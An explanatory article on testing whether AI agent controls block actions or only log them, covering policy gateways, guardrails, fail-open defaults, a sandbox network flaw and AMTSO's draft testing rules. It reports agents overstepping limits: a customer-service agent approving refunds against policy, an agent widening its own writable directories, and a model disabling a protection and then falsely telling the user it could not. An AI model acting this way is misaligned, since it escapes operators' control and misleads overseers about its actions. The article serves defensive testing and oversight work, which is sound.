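# How to verify that an AI agent control blocks an action rather than only logging it

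## What it means for a control to block an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, which are programs for tasks such as running code, sending messages or changing records. Companies give agents tools so that people don't have to carry out each step of the work. But a model can misread a business rule, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or a web page (prompt injection). Operators therefore add controls, which are mechanisms outside the model meant to limit what the agent can do.

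A control blocks an action when it prevents the action from taking effect. Detection is weaker because the control only recognises the action and records or reports it, and the action may still take effect. The same product can often do either, depending on a setting, and its records of the two use nearly the same wording. An operator who sees only that a control reacted to a forbidden action therefore can't yet tell whether the action happened.

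Suppose a customer-service agent may issue refunds only under $500, but it tries to refund $800 after a customer complains about an order. The South Korean outlet Digital Today reports that Suja Viswesan, IBM's vice president of software cybersecurity, described a similar real case, in which a customer-service agent ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself.

### The path of one tool call

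An agent's model cannot pay anybody itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the model outputs a structured request, the application around it runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation so the model can continue. In the refund case, this request, which developers call a tool call, is a short piece of text that names the refund tool and gives an order number and an amount, 800. No money has moved at this point, and whether any does depends on the software that receives the text.

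In the simplest arrangement, that software runs every call it gets. A more careful operator adds a checkpoint that each call must pass before it runs. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells one called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. It consists of a gateway between the agent and its tools, and a policy engine that compares each call with written rules before the tool runs. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for putting the checkpoint outside the model. It reasons that nobody can predict a model's decisions with certainty, so a security design has to treat the model as an untrusted actor that can't be relied on to enforce its own limits.

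AWS's *Policy Overview* uses a $500 refund limit as its worked example. The gateway receives the tool call together with a login token that identifies the user. From these it builds an authorization request containing the caller's identity, the requested action, the gateway the request came through, and the arguments of the call. The policy engine then checks that the caller is an authenticated user with the name "refund-agent", that the action is the refund tool at the right gateway, and that the amount is less than $500. AWS's sample call is for $450 and passes.

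The engine denies the $800 call because no rule in the example permits a refund of that amount, even though no rule forbids it. A refund of exactly $500 fails for the same reason. Operators can also write explicit prohibitions, and one matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions. The amount needs checking because it comes from the model, whereas the user's identity comes from the token, which the model cannot alter.

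The enforcement point, which here is the gateway, turns the verdict into allowing or stopping the action. If the verdict is to allow, the gateway forwards the call, the refund tool runs and the customer gets the money. If the verdict is to deny and the gateway acts on it, the tool never receives the call and the agent gets an error instead. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* shows such an error, with the words "Tool Execution Denied" and an error flag set to true. The model might then apologise to the customer, pass the case to a person or look for another way to finish the task.

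That last possibility matters because a checkpoint covers only the traffic that passes through it. If the payment system also accepts requests that bypass the gateway, the $500 rule doesn't apply to them. Within the gateway, AWS applies the rules only to a server's tools and always lets through any prompts and data resources the server also offers. A check inside the operator's application normally can't stop tools that run on Anthropic's own servers, such as web search and code execution, because the application learns of those calls after the work is complete.

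### Block, alert, log entry, refusal

If the control blocks the $800 refund, the refund tool never runs and the customer's balance doesn't change. If the control sends an alert, someone on the operations team gets a message about an over-limit refund. That message may accompany a block, or it may arrive an hour after the customer has the money. If the control only logs, it writes its verdict to a file, nobody is notified, and the refund goes out unless something else stops it.

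A model refusal happens earlier on the path. The model replies that it cannot refund so much and never emits the tool call, so the control has nothing to check. The money stays with the company, as it would after a block, but the control remains untested. A reworded complaint or next month's version of the model may produce the tool call, and the refusal doesn't show how the control would handle it. Anthropic's interface reports "refusal" as a separate stop reason, but a refusal written in the text of an ordinary answer is harder to detect because software processes it like any other finished reply.

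An action may also not happen because the tool it needs is missing from the list the model receives. AWS's gateway leaves out any tool that the rules would deny in all circumstances. The refund tool stays on the list because the rules permit small refunds.

Dashboards tend to count verdicts, which can make blocked actions look the same as actions that were only logged. Kanno (2025), a consultant at the Japanese firm Classmethod, ran into this problem within days of the preview release of AWS's product. In *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, Kanno put a sample refund tool with a $1,000 limit behind the gateway. Kanno chose log-only mode, in which a control evaluates actions and records its verdicts but stops nothing, and requested refunds of $500 and $2,000.

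Both requests succeeded. The response to the larger one included the message "Refund of $2000 processed successfully", and the gateway's log entries for the two calls looked alike apart from the amounts. The trace, a more detailed record of each step, showed the decision on the $2,000 refund as DENY. The dashboard's chart of policy decisions also counted denials, so the $1,000 rule would have appeared to be working even though the refund went through. When the gateway did stop a call, in enforcement mode, Kanno's log had an error flag and the text "Tool Execution Denied".

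This was one person's trial of a preview version, and the evidence that the refund went through is the sample tool's own message. The trial still shows that an action can go through even when a denial is recorded. AWS did make the difference visible. A field in the same trace had the value LOG_ONLY, and AWS's *Gateway details*, which documents the dashboard, describes a chart that lists each policy engine's enforcement mode beside its allows and denies. However, the chart of decisions over time counts allows and denies without showing the mode.

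Other products also spread this information across several screens. In automation company UiPath's agent platform, an operator can set a guardrail (a control that inspects prompts, outputs or tool calls and returns a verdict on them) either to block or only to log. According to UiPath's *Monitoring guardrails*, the debug panel shows which guardrail was triggered and why, while the trace view also shows the action that followed. An operator who checks only the debug panel therefore can't tell whether the guardrail blocked anything or only logged it.

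A model's refusal can also be mistaken for a block. A dashboard that counts completed over-limit refunds will show zero whether the gateway blocked the $800 call, the model declined to make it, or no customer asked for one that day.

### Which controls can stop an action

The easiest limit to add is an instruction in the prompt, such as "never refund more than $500". The instruction makes the forbidden call less likely, but it can't stop the call once the model has emitted it. AWS's security engineers note that prompt injection or model error can bypass such instructions. Strictly speaking, an instruction isn't a control, because nothing outside the model enforces it.

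Text guardrails check the inputs and outputs of the model and its tools for harmful content, prompt injection or sensitive data. They can stop an action only if an enforcement point holds the action until the guardrail returns a result, then applies that result. AWS made this connection in June 2026. Its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes a gateway that evaluates the guardrail results itself, outside the agent's code. Even then, such a guardrail is poorly suited to the refund problem, because a polite request to refund $800 contains nothing offensive or secret.

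Policies on tool calls, like the $500 rule, can block an action if the call goes through the enforcement point and the operator has turned enforcement on. A developer can also write the limit into the refund tool's own code. AWS considers this more robust than a prompt but hard to audit once dozens of tools each contain their own checks.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits the files, networks and systems an agent can reach, and network isolation limits the connections it can make. Both can stop an action without evaluating it, because an agent with no route to the payment system cannot issue refunds. However, a network rule that lets the agent reach the payment system cannot allow a $450 refund and block an $800 one.

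A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards cannot stop the actions recorded in them, but it can prompt a person to reverse a refund or suspend the agent before it issues another. Network security has long made the same distinction. A US defence security guide, reproduced on the site ATO Pathways, contrasts an inline intrusion prevention system, which can drop malicious traffic, with a passive detection system, which receives a copy of the traffic. The passive system can notify staff and set firewall rules for later traffic, but it cannot stop the attack itself. The guide describes the inline system as preferable.

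A person can also be a control. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. This check stops the $800 refund if the tool waits for the answer and the person reads the request. AWS's engineers consider human approval useful for critical operations, but they warn of approval fatigue if it is the main safeguard.

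### Why log-only modes exist

Vendors recommend a setting that lets forbidden actions through, because a new rule can break legitimate work. In an example from AWS's security engineers, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold-tier customers, and a second forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each rule may look reasonable to the person who wrote it, but a prohibition overrides a permission, so the second rule blocks every refund that the first permits.

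AWS's software can find that contradiction by analysing the rules before anyone switches them on. But only real traffic will reveal that the returns department has been paying out $600 on damaged furniture for years with a manager's approval. This is why the notice Kanno found in the AWS console advises operators to try policies in log-only mode first, to avoid unintended denials and harm to production traffic.

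Guardrails need such a trial even more, because many of them return a confidence score and the operator has to choose the threshold for acting on it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* notes that a threshold set too low blocks legitimate requests, while one set too high may let threats through. It recommends that operators start with a plausible threshold such as 0.7, collect scores from days or weeks of production traffic, and compare them with examples that people have classified as benign or malicious before enforcing the rule. The new rule provides no protection during this trial.

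The practice is much older than AI agents. SELinux, a part of the Linux operating system that restricts what each program can access, has a permissive mode that logs denials but "does not actually deny any operations", according to Red Hat's *SELinux States and Modes*. Red Hat, which distributes Linux to businesses, calls the mode helpful for developing policies but advises against using it on production systems.

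Misleading log entries are just as old. Red Hat's *Denials for Permissive Domains* shows two pairs of log records from November 2008, in which a web server tries to access a file that the policy puts off limits. Both pairs contain the word "denied". In the first pair, the system call record has "success=no". In the second, logged after an administrator made the web server's domain permissive, it has "success=yes", and the server got access. Counting denials doesn't help much either, because a permissive system logs each one only once in the current release, according to Red Hat's *Changing SELinux to permissive mode*.

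Web browsers offer the same choice. A Content Security Policy is a list, sent by a website, of the places from which its pages may load scripts, images and other material. A strict new policy can easily break a working page. http.dev's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only* describes a trial run in which the browser reports each violation to the site's operator but still loads the material. Browsers have widely supported this report-only header since August 2016, according to MDN's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header*. The MDN page also warns that the policy has no effect if the operator doesn't specify where to send the reports, because the browser then loads forbidden scripts without reporting them.

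## How a control can record a violation without stopping it

### One product, two log-only settings

After a log-only trial, an operator still has to switch enforcement on. AWS's AgentCore Policy, which left preview in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026), has two settings for this. The first applies to the whole policy engine, and the operator sets it to ENFORCE or LOG_ONLY when attaching the engine to a gateway. The second applies to each policy and can be ACTIVE or LOG_ONLY. AWS suggests using the engine setting to observe all the rules before any of them takes effect, and the policy setting to try out one new rule while the existing ones keep blocking.

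For each tool call, the policy engine computes a decision from the ACTIVE policies alone. It also evaluates the LOG_ONLY policies but reports their results separately. The gateway then carries out the decision only if the engine is in ENFORCE mode.

In the $800 refund example, the operator might have written one active rule that permits all refunds and another that forbids refunds of $500 or more.

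| Engine mode | Mode of the rule against large refunds | What happens to the $800 refund | What the engine records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE | ACTIVE | The gateway denies it | Deny |
| ENFORCE | LOG_ONLY | It goes through, unless another active rule forbids it | Allow, plus a note that the rule would have changed the decision |
| LOG_ONLY | ACTIVE | It goes through | Deny |
| LOG_ONLY | LOG_ONLY | It goes through | Allow, plus a note that the rule would have changed the decision |

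An ACTIVE rule in a LOG_ONLY engine is the easiest combination to misread. The rule looks switched on and the engine records a denial, but the gateway does not enforce the decision, so no policy can block a call. Kanno's $2,000 refund went through on such an engine. Kanno's trace gave the reason for the denial as "Policy evaluation denied due to no determining policies", and the error message for a call that the gateway did stop contained the same words.

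AWS's sample output can also mislead anyone who reads only the status column. It lists two policies as "ACTIVE", which presumably means that they are ready for evaluation, but at most one of them blocks anything. The first, a filter against violent content, has the enforcement mode LOG_ONLY. The second, a refund limit, blocks nothing if the engine only logs, and the listing leaves out the engine's mode.

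The effect of LOG_ONLY mode also depends on whether a rule permits or prohibits an action. The $500 limit in AWS's worked example is a permission for smaller refunds. If an operator puts that permission into LOG_ONLY mode while the engine is enforcing, no active rule permits any refund, so the gateway denies the $450 one as well. Customers will quickly complain about that, but they won't complain when a prohibition goes into LOG_ONLY mode, because every refund then succeeds.

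AWS's guide gives enforcement as the default for both settings, so a gateway is normally in log-only mode because someone chose it. AWS's interface reference, *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*, marks the engine's mode as a required field. One command can also move an ACTIVE policy back to LOG_ONLY without changing its name, ID or definition. A limit that blocked refunds in March may therefore only log them in April, which is one reason to retest after changes.

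### The number that ends a trial

AWS provides metrics to help operators decide when a trial can end. LogOnlyMatches counts the requests on which a LOG_ONLY policy fired. LogOnlyDecisionFlips counts the requests on which the policy would have changed the decision if it had been active. The counts differ when another policy already determines the decision. For example, if an active policy forbids all refunds to a suspended customer, an $800 request from that customer raises the LOG_ONLY policy's LogOnlyMatches by one but doesn't change its LogOnlyDecisionFlips.

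The engine calculates flips for each trial policy against all the active policies but not the other trial policies, so the count may not predict what will happen if the operator promotes two trial policies together.

According to AWS, a flip count that stays at zero means that promoting the policy won't block current traffic. That helps a returns department worried about its $600 furniture refunds, but it doesn't show that the policy will block a violation. If a shop processes 10,000 refunds in two weeks, all under $500, the flip count for a rule against larger refunds will be zero even if a mistake keeps the rule from ever matching. An attacker in the third week will make requests that the trial never included.

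The count can stay at zero even if an attack occurs during the trial, because the policy doesn't fire if a guardrail scores the attack below its threshold. A separate metric, LogOnlyEvalIncomplete, flags requests for which the engine only partly evaluated the trial policies, so some of their matches and flips may be missing.

Rules that can't match are easy to write. AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* states, in a note marked "Important", that a rule must identify a tool by its target's name and the tool's name, joined by three underscores. The sample code below the note creates a target called RefundTool, but its rules refer to RefundTarget, and its test calls use two underscores.

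A prohibition with the wrong name, such as the emergency stop on refunds in the same example, would match nothing, and its count would stay at zero throughout a trial. A permission with the same error would at least deny everything. AWS validates rules when operators create them and may catch the mismatch, but its sample command for creating a log-only filter sets the validator to ignore all findings.

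### Checks that only report

AWS's product enforces by default, but Cisco's DefenseClaw, which inspects the prompts, answers and tool calls of coding agents, starts with its guardrail off. When an operator turns the guardrail on, it runs in observe mode, which only logs. Blocking requires a further switch to action mode, in which a high or critical finding on a tool call stops the call.

Some checks can't block, whatever the operator chooses. Redpanda, a data software company, sells a gateway called Agentic Data Plane that sits between applications and language models. One of its checks, automated reasoning, tests a model's answer against rules in formal logic. Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests* states, "Automated reasoning never blocks." The check writes its findings to the trace, and the customer's application has to act on them.

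Redpanda's other policies can block, but each also has a "detect" action for trying out a change without enforcing it. Redpanda's troubleshooting advice lists other reasons a guardrail may do nothing. For example, the gateway skips a disabled guardrail, even though its configuration remains on the page. A guardrail also has no effect on a model provider that doesn't reference it, or on requests that go straight to the provider.

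A setting can also lose its effect when two products are used together. The security company Pangea sells a monitoring service that customers can connect to Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building company agents. Pangea's rules can normally transform data, for instance by masking part of it, but Copilot Studio's interface accepts only a verdict to allow or block the whole tool call. According to Pangea, a rule set to transform data runs in report-only mode and allows the request. An operator who set a rule to remove card numbers from outgoing messages would get a report, but the messages would still be sent with the numbers in them.

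### Verdicts that arrive after the tool has run

A guardrail that can stop an agent may still trigger too late to prevent an action. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, includes input guardrails, which check the user's request. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, these start alongside the model by default to keep the user's wait short, so the model may already have run tools by the time a guardrail triggers.

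Suppose the guardrail needs two seconds to detect a fraudulent refund request, and the model calls the refund tool after one. The guardrail then triggers, the SDK raises an error and the run stops, but the customer still has the $800.

The SDK raises the same error whether a guardrail detects a violation before the model starts or afterward. In the sample code of OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the application responds to that error by printing "Guardrail blocked the request." The message is accurate there because the sample sets `runInParallel` to false, which makes the model wait for the guardrail to finish. If a developer deletes that line, the guardrail runs in parallel with the model by default, and the application prints the same message even when a tool has already run. OpenAI recommends waiting when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high, and running in parallel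 when speed matters more.

Waiting for the input guardrail to finish doesn't ensure that every later action is checked. In a chain of agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent. Output guardrails check only the final answer, so they can withhold a message confirming the refund but can't stop the refund itself. OpenAI therefore advises developers who need a check on every tool call to put it next to the tool that has the side effect. The SDK's tool guardrails do this and can reject a call before it executes, but they apply only to tools that developers define as functions. They don't check tools that OpenAI hosts or the SDK's built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying patches.

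The SDK can also pause a run until a person approves the action. In OpenAI's example, an agent tries to cancel order 123, and the run stops before the cancellation. The sample application then prints "Approval required" and approves the action in the next line of code, without asking anyone. This keeps the example short, and a real application would put a decision there. If a developer copied the code unchanged, the log would record each approval request, but the agent could cancel any order without a person's approval.

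A check that finishes before the tool starts can prevent harm, but only harm it detects. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested one such check, a guard that reviewed each proposed tool call, on agents with skills (reusable written instructions) for ordinary tasks. If the guard blocked a call, the call never reached the environment and the run ended.

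With the guard, the share of runs with at least one unsafe action fell from 66.2% to 20.0% on harmful requests in a benchmark of long computer tasks, and from 86.7% to 44.0% in simulated household tasks. The guard had allowed the remaining unsafe actions. It also lowered the agents' accuracy on legitimate tasks by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points across the study's three benchmarks.

On the computer tasks, agents with the guard completed the harmful objective in 3.1% of runs but took an unsafe action in 20.0%. Ending a run doesn't undo the steps before it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that counting completed harmful tasks misses these violations.

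### When the check itself fails

Controls are programs that sometimes crash or answer late, and many of them call another model or service over a network. A control fails open if the action goes ahead without a verdict, and fails closed if the action is blocked for lack of one.

Copilot Studio fails open by default. If the customer has connected an outside threat detection service, Copilot Studio sends it the proposed action before each tool call and waits one second for a reply. If none arrives in time, the agent "assumes approval and continues", as Microsoft wrote when announcing the feature. A service that takes 1.2 seconds could therefore correctly decide to block an email, and record that decision, after the agent has already sent it.

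Microsoft's prerelease documentation says administrators can choose what happens when a reply is late or returns an error. The default is "Allow the agent to respond", and the alternative is "Block the query". However, a later note says the tool will run if no decision arrives within one second, and makes no exception for the second option. Pangea says Copilot Studio applies whichever behaviour the administrator has configured. "Block the query" probably works as its name suggests, but an administrator who depends on it has reason to check.

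Cisco's *Fail modes* describes several DefenseClaw settings of this kind. One governs what happens when the gateway gives an unusable answer, such as malformed data or a reply with no action in it. Another governs what happens when the gateway can't be reached or reports a server error. A developer can also override the first setting for a single terminal session. By default, the tool runs in all of these cases, with a warning.

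An older setting, `claude_code.fail_mode`, defaults to "closed", but the scripts that decide whether to stop a tool don't read it. An operator can see "closed" beside the agent's name in the configuration and still have a system that fails open. Cisco labels the old fields in its editor to steer people towards the one that works, but the editor still lets them change the old ones.

Cisco argues for failing open because it considers a brief gap in inspection less harmful than a developer's tool that stops working whenever the gateway restarts. It recommends making both settings fail closed only for regulated systems that serve several customers and can't miss an inspection. Even for what it calls strict production use by a single customer, its recommended settings let tools run while the gateway is down.

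An error code can also determine whether a control blocks an action or only reports a problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets developers attach their own scripts, called hooks, that run before a tool call. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, a hook that exited with code 2 blocked the call. With any other error code, Claude Code showed the user the error and continued. Programs commonly exit with code 1 when they crash, so a hook that crashed while examining a forbidden command would have let the command run.

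When a control fails open, the record it leaves matters almost as much as the decision to fail open. OpenAI has a separate guardrails library for Python developers who call its models. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, a guardrail that can't run, perhaps because its model name is misspelt, returns `tripwire_triggered=False` by default. A guardrail that checks a request and finds nothing wrong returns the same value. If an application stores only this value, its logs will look the same whether the guardrail found no violations or never ran. OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe" and offers a stricter mode, "fail-secure", that raises an error instead.

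Merge, which also sells guardrails for agents' tool calls, lets the call continue when an evaluation fails too, but records an evaluation failure rather than a pass. It calls this a deliberate trade-off and tells customers to watch for these entries in their alerts. A forbidden action can still happen during an outage, but the operator can find out afterwards that it wasn't checked.

Redpanda publishes a gateway design that fails closed. If the gateway can't complete a guardrail evaluation, it rejects the request with error 502 and the message "guardrail evaluation failed". When a guardrail evaluates a request and blocks it, the agent normally gets error 403 instead, so someone reading the records can tell a blocked request from a failed evaluation. The guardrail needs an AWS credential to run, so if the credential expires, the gateway can reject legitimate requests until someone renews it.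 The design covers only requests to language models, and the rule about error 502 doesn't apply when the provider is Amazon Bedrock, which runs the guardrail itself as part of the model call.

For agents that do authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable. The same reasoning applies to an agent that pays refunds, since a delayed refund is easier to correct than a fraudulent one. An agent that only drafts replies for staff to read is better suited to failing open. Watching a working guardrail block an action doesn't test either fallback, because the fallback operates only when the guardrail isn't working properly.

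### Defects in the enforcement code

Sometimes the settings are right and the check runs on time, but the code mishandles the result. For example, the sample guardrail in OpenAI's guide to the Agents SDK uses a model to check whether the user wants help with maths homework, and is supposed to stop the request if so. Its condition is reversed, so it triggers when the answer is no. When a user does ask for homework help, the guardrail stores the correct verdict but lets the request through. The corresponding sample in *Guardrails and human review* has the condition right.

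A more serious defect affected Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, which restricts the files and network connections available to a program. Claude Code uses it for its network sandbox. An operator lists the internet domains the program may contact, and one who wants no network access would naturally leave the list empty.

When an operator allowed no domains, the strictest configuration available, the sandbox did not properly enforce its network restrictions, and code inside it could make requests to the outside. This description comes from the official advisory on the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-66479 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL) reproduces the advisory in *GHSA-9gqj-5w7c-vx47* (2025).

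A log-only mode records forbidden connections, but the advisory for this defect mentions no such record. The operator's evidence of protection was the configuration, with its empty list. A working sandbox blocks connections to unapproved hosts silently, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. The lack of messages about blocked traffic would therefore not have alerted anyone.

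Anthropic released the fix on November 26, 2025, and the advisory followed on December 4. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) lists every version before 0.0.16 as affected and rates the flaw's severity as low, at 2.3 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a score of 1.8, also low, under a newer version of the same scoring system.

GitLab reached its score by assuming an attacker who already has local access and high privileges, and who can gain only limited access to confidential data. Those assumptions may suit a general ranking of software flaws, but they offer little reassurance to an operator who relied on the sandbox to keep an agent off the internet. INCIBE and GitLab both classify the flaw as a "protection mechanism failure", which better describes that operator's problem.

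The vulnerability researcher Aonan Guan objected to how Anthropic disclosed the flaw to users. Anthropic's advisory named the Sandbox Runtime library but not Claude Code, and Guan argued that most Claude Code users don't know the library exists. Guan wrote in the disclosure that a team running the affected configuration between October 20, when the sandbox became generally available, and November 26 "had no way to know the sandbox was effectively off" and received no notice afterwards. Anthropic's reply, printed in SecurityWeek, concerned a later flaw in the same sandbox. Guan reported that flaw in April 2026, and the company said it had already found and fixed it.

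## What evidence shows that an action was blocked

### Reading, asking and testing

An operator who gave Anthropic's sandbox an empty list of permitted domains could have shown an auditor a strict configuration that the sandbox wasn't enforcing. Reading the configuration is only one way to assess a control. The US standards institute NIST describes three methods, called examine, interview and test, in the current revision of Special Publication 800-53A, Pillitteri's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2022).

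An assessor examines a control by reading or inspecting its specifications, its mechanism or the activity around it. In the refund case, that means reading the $500 rule and checking that the policy engine is in ENFORCE mode. The mode check would have exposed the log-only setting in Kanno's trial. The assessor also interviews people in the organisation, and might learn that someone moved the rule to LOG_ONLY in April after complaints from the returns department. Finally, the assessor tests the control by running the mechanism under specified conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do.

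The settings were right, so examining them wouldn't have revealed the sandbox defect, but a test with the same empty list could have. NIST's definition of a test is broad, however. If the operator expects no $800 refund and none appears, the actual result matches the expected one, even if the model didn't make the call and the gateway never received it. In its 2021 announcement of the draft revision, NIST warned that assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork". For agents, a tester also needs a rule for which results count as evidence of a block.

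### When a test is valid

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a group of security vendors and testing laboratories, has written such a rule in its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), which covers products that claim to protect AI agents. Its contributors work for vendors such as F-Secure and Gen Digital and for laboratories such as AV-TEST. AMTSO released a draft for public comment in June 2026, and its *Documents* page gives September 2 as the adoption date. The rules described here come from the June draft, version 0.1, which the working group could still revise after comments closed on July 20.

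Under the draft, a test case is normally valid only if the harmful outcome can occur in the same environment when the product is absent, disabled or set not to intervene. Testers check this with a baseline run. In the refund case, the operator puts the policy engine in log-only mode, has the agent request the $800 refund, and confirms that a test customer's balance rises by $800. The operator then switches the engine to ENFORCE and repeats the request. If the balance stays the same and nothing else has changed, the gateway probably blocked the refund. Kanno's $2,000 refund, which succeeded in log-only mode, was in effect a baseline run.

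Without a baseline, a missing refund doesn't show that the gateway blocked it. The order number might be wrong, the payment service might be down, or the test account might lack permission to issue refunds. In each case, a gateway in log-only mode could still record a DENY in the trace. The operator would then see a DENY and an unchanged balance even though the gateway hadn't blocked anything.

AMTSO also calls for a baseline for legitimate work, so the tester should confirm that a $450 refund succeeds. Repeating that request with the gateway enforcing shows whether the gateway allows this refund while blocking the $800 one, since a gateway that rejects every call would also pass the $800 test.

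The draft recommends, as a stronger approach, running a baseline both before and after the protected run, because agent tests can stop working without anyone noticing. An outside server may become unreachable, a tool may no longer register with the agent, or a model update may prevent the attack before it reaches the product. Suppose the vendor updates the model between the morning baseline and the afternoon test, and the new version declines large refunds. The afternoon result would look like a block, but an evening baseline would reveal the problem because the $800 refund would also fail without the gateway.

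Testers normally also have to reset the agent's conversation and memory between runs. An agent that remembers an earlier denial may not try the call again, and the tester would then credit the gateway with stopping a call that the agent never made. Even after a reset, a model can respond differently to the same request, so AMTSO advises repeated runs where this affects the result. A baseline run lets the harm happen, so the draft calls for synthetic data and servers that the tester controls.

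### Six outcomes for one refund

The draft sorts results into six classes. Applied to the $800 refund, they look like this:

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Prevented | The gateway denies the call, the refund tool never runs and the balance stays the same |
| Detected but not prevented | The gateway records a denial in log-only mode, and the customer gets $800 |
| Model refusal | The model tells the customer it can't refund that much and never calls the tool |
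| Model recognition | The model remarks that the request looks suspicious but pays the refund anyway, and the gateway doesn't react |
| Missed or successful attack | The customer gets $800, and no control reacts |
| Inconclusive | The balance stays the same, but the payment service was down for part of the run and the tester can't tell why |

A transcript in which the model writes that a request may be fraudulent can be mistaken for evidence of a block, even when the money was still sent and the control did nothing. AMTSO's draft doesn't credit the product for the model's recognition, and credits it for a refusal only if the product demonstrably caused it. Under the draft, testers should report refusals separately because buyers can learn something about the model from them.

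A product counts as preventing an attack if it stops the attack at any point before the harm occurs. If a text guardrail misses an instruction hidden in a customer's email but the gateway stops the resulting refund, the product has prevented the harm. If the product raises an alert after sensitive data has reached an outside server, it has only detected the attack.

The draft also counts a request for human approval as prevention, which is generous because the prompt stops a refund only if the person says no. AMTSO partly corrects for this by asking for reports that distinguish automatic blocking from user approval and describe whether the prompt gives a reasonable person enough information to decide. Reports must also state the product's configuration and deployment mode.

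### Evidence from outside the product

AMTSO advises testers to prefer observable evidence to the vendor's claims. Its list of observable evidence includes network captures, traces of tool calls and changes in the test environment, but it also includes the product's own logs and verdicts, and Kanno's misleading DENY was such a verdict.

A tester therefore needs records from both sides of the enforcement point. The customer's balance can't rule out that the model refused, and the gateway's log doesn't always show whether the tool ran. If a product publishes only totals, the draft suggests checking from the test environment whether the call reached its destination, whether data arrived at a server the tester controls, or whether a file or account changed.

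The model's own account is weaker evidence than either record. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) describes an experimental run in which a model switched off a protection in its configuration and then told the user that it couldn't switch it off. Hossain and Mahmud counted the change as made because they had read the configuration file.

### An experiment that counts attempts

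Hossain and Mahmud tested Dispach, their own software for running agents, which gives each agent a tool for editing its configuration file. A user had once asked an agent to create a file in the home directory, where the agent had no permission to write. The agent added the home directory to its list of writable locations and then created the file.

In response, they built a "containment floor", a check inside the configuration tool that refuses changes to six protected settings, including where the agent may write, who may send it messages and which network address it listens on. The agent can still change settings that give it abilities, such as its schedule.

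The experiment used 18 requests. Six explicitly asked for a protected change. Six asked for a result, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, that the agent could most easily get by changing a protected setting. The other six asked for legitimate changes that should succeed. For each request, Hossain and Mahmud used the arguments that reached the tool to determine whether the model had attempted a protected change, and checked whether the new value was in the file at the end of the turn.

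Before involving any model, the test program wrote each protected setting to a scratch copy of the file, with the floor absent, and read it back. All six changes worked. This check separates what the software permits from what a model does. The main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, never changed the list of permitted senders in 12 unprotected cases. Without the mechanical check, a tester couldn't have told whether that change was impossible or the model hadn't made it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did make the change in a small pilot.

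In preliminary runs, the main model also didn't attempt the harmful action. It declined to create the file and left the configuration alone when the requests didn't give the agent permission to change its settings. The original incident had involved such permission, so Hossain and Mahmud added it to every request.

They then compared no protection, three versions of a prohibition in the prompt, and two versions of the floor. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna on the requests that involved protected settings.

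| Protection | Requests with an attempted change | Requests with a saved change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 72 | 25 of 72 |
| Prompt that names the settings | 10 of 72 | 10 of 72 |
| Prompt that describes the effects | 19 of 72 | 19 of 72 |
| Prompt that does both | 4 of 36 | 4 of 36 |
| Floor, with a neutral tool description | 26 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Floor, with a tool description that names the settings | 25 of 71 | 0 of 71 |

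The prompts reduced how often the model attempted a change, but every attempt it still made succeeded. With the floor, the model attempted changes about as often as with no protection but never saved one. An operator who looked only at the final files would see fewer changes with a good prompt and none with the floor, and could easily conclude that the floor had also reduced attempts.

How well the prompts worked also depended heavily on how the request was worded. When requests named the settings, the model saved changes in 17 of 36 cases without protection and in none with the prohibition that named those settings. When requests only described a goal, it saved changes in 8 of 36 cases without that prompt and 10 of 36 with it. The prompt that described the effects stopped every request phrased as a goal but did not reduce saved changes on direct requests, which went from 17 to 19. A tester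 who wrote every request in the vocabulary of the prompt would have seen no saved changes and missed these failures.

Adding a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, brings the total for the floor to 167 requests. The models attempted a protected write in 65 of them, and no changes were saved. Hossain and Mahmud's abstract describes this as none of 167 protected writes, but in the other 102 requests the model attempted no protected write, so the floor had nothing to refuse. They are clearer later: "The zero follows from the code; the 65 is the measurement."

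Dispach also comes with a test in which an agent reads six hostile web pages. Three runs on two models produced no harmful actions because the models attempted none, so the gate that is supposed to stop such actions never had to make a decision. By AMTSO's rule, those runs are not evidence of whether the gate blocks.

Legitimate changes worked about as often with the floor (22 of 35) as without protection (21 of 36), so the floor didn't reach zero by blocking everything. Many of the failures happened because the model didn't find the right setting.

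The study is limited because Hossain and Mahmud tested their own product and used six wordings for each type of request. Repeated runs of one wording aren't independent. The floor protects only against changes made through the configuration tool, and Hossain and Mahmud warn that anyone relying on it must not give the agent a shell, which would let the agent run commands directly on the computer.

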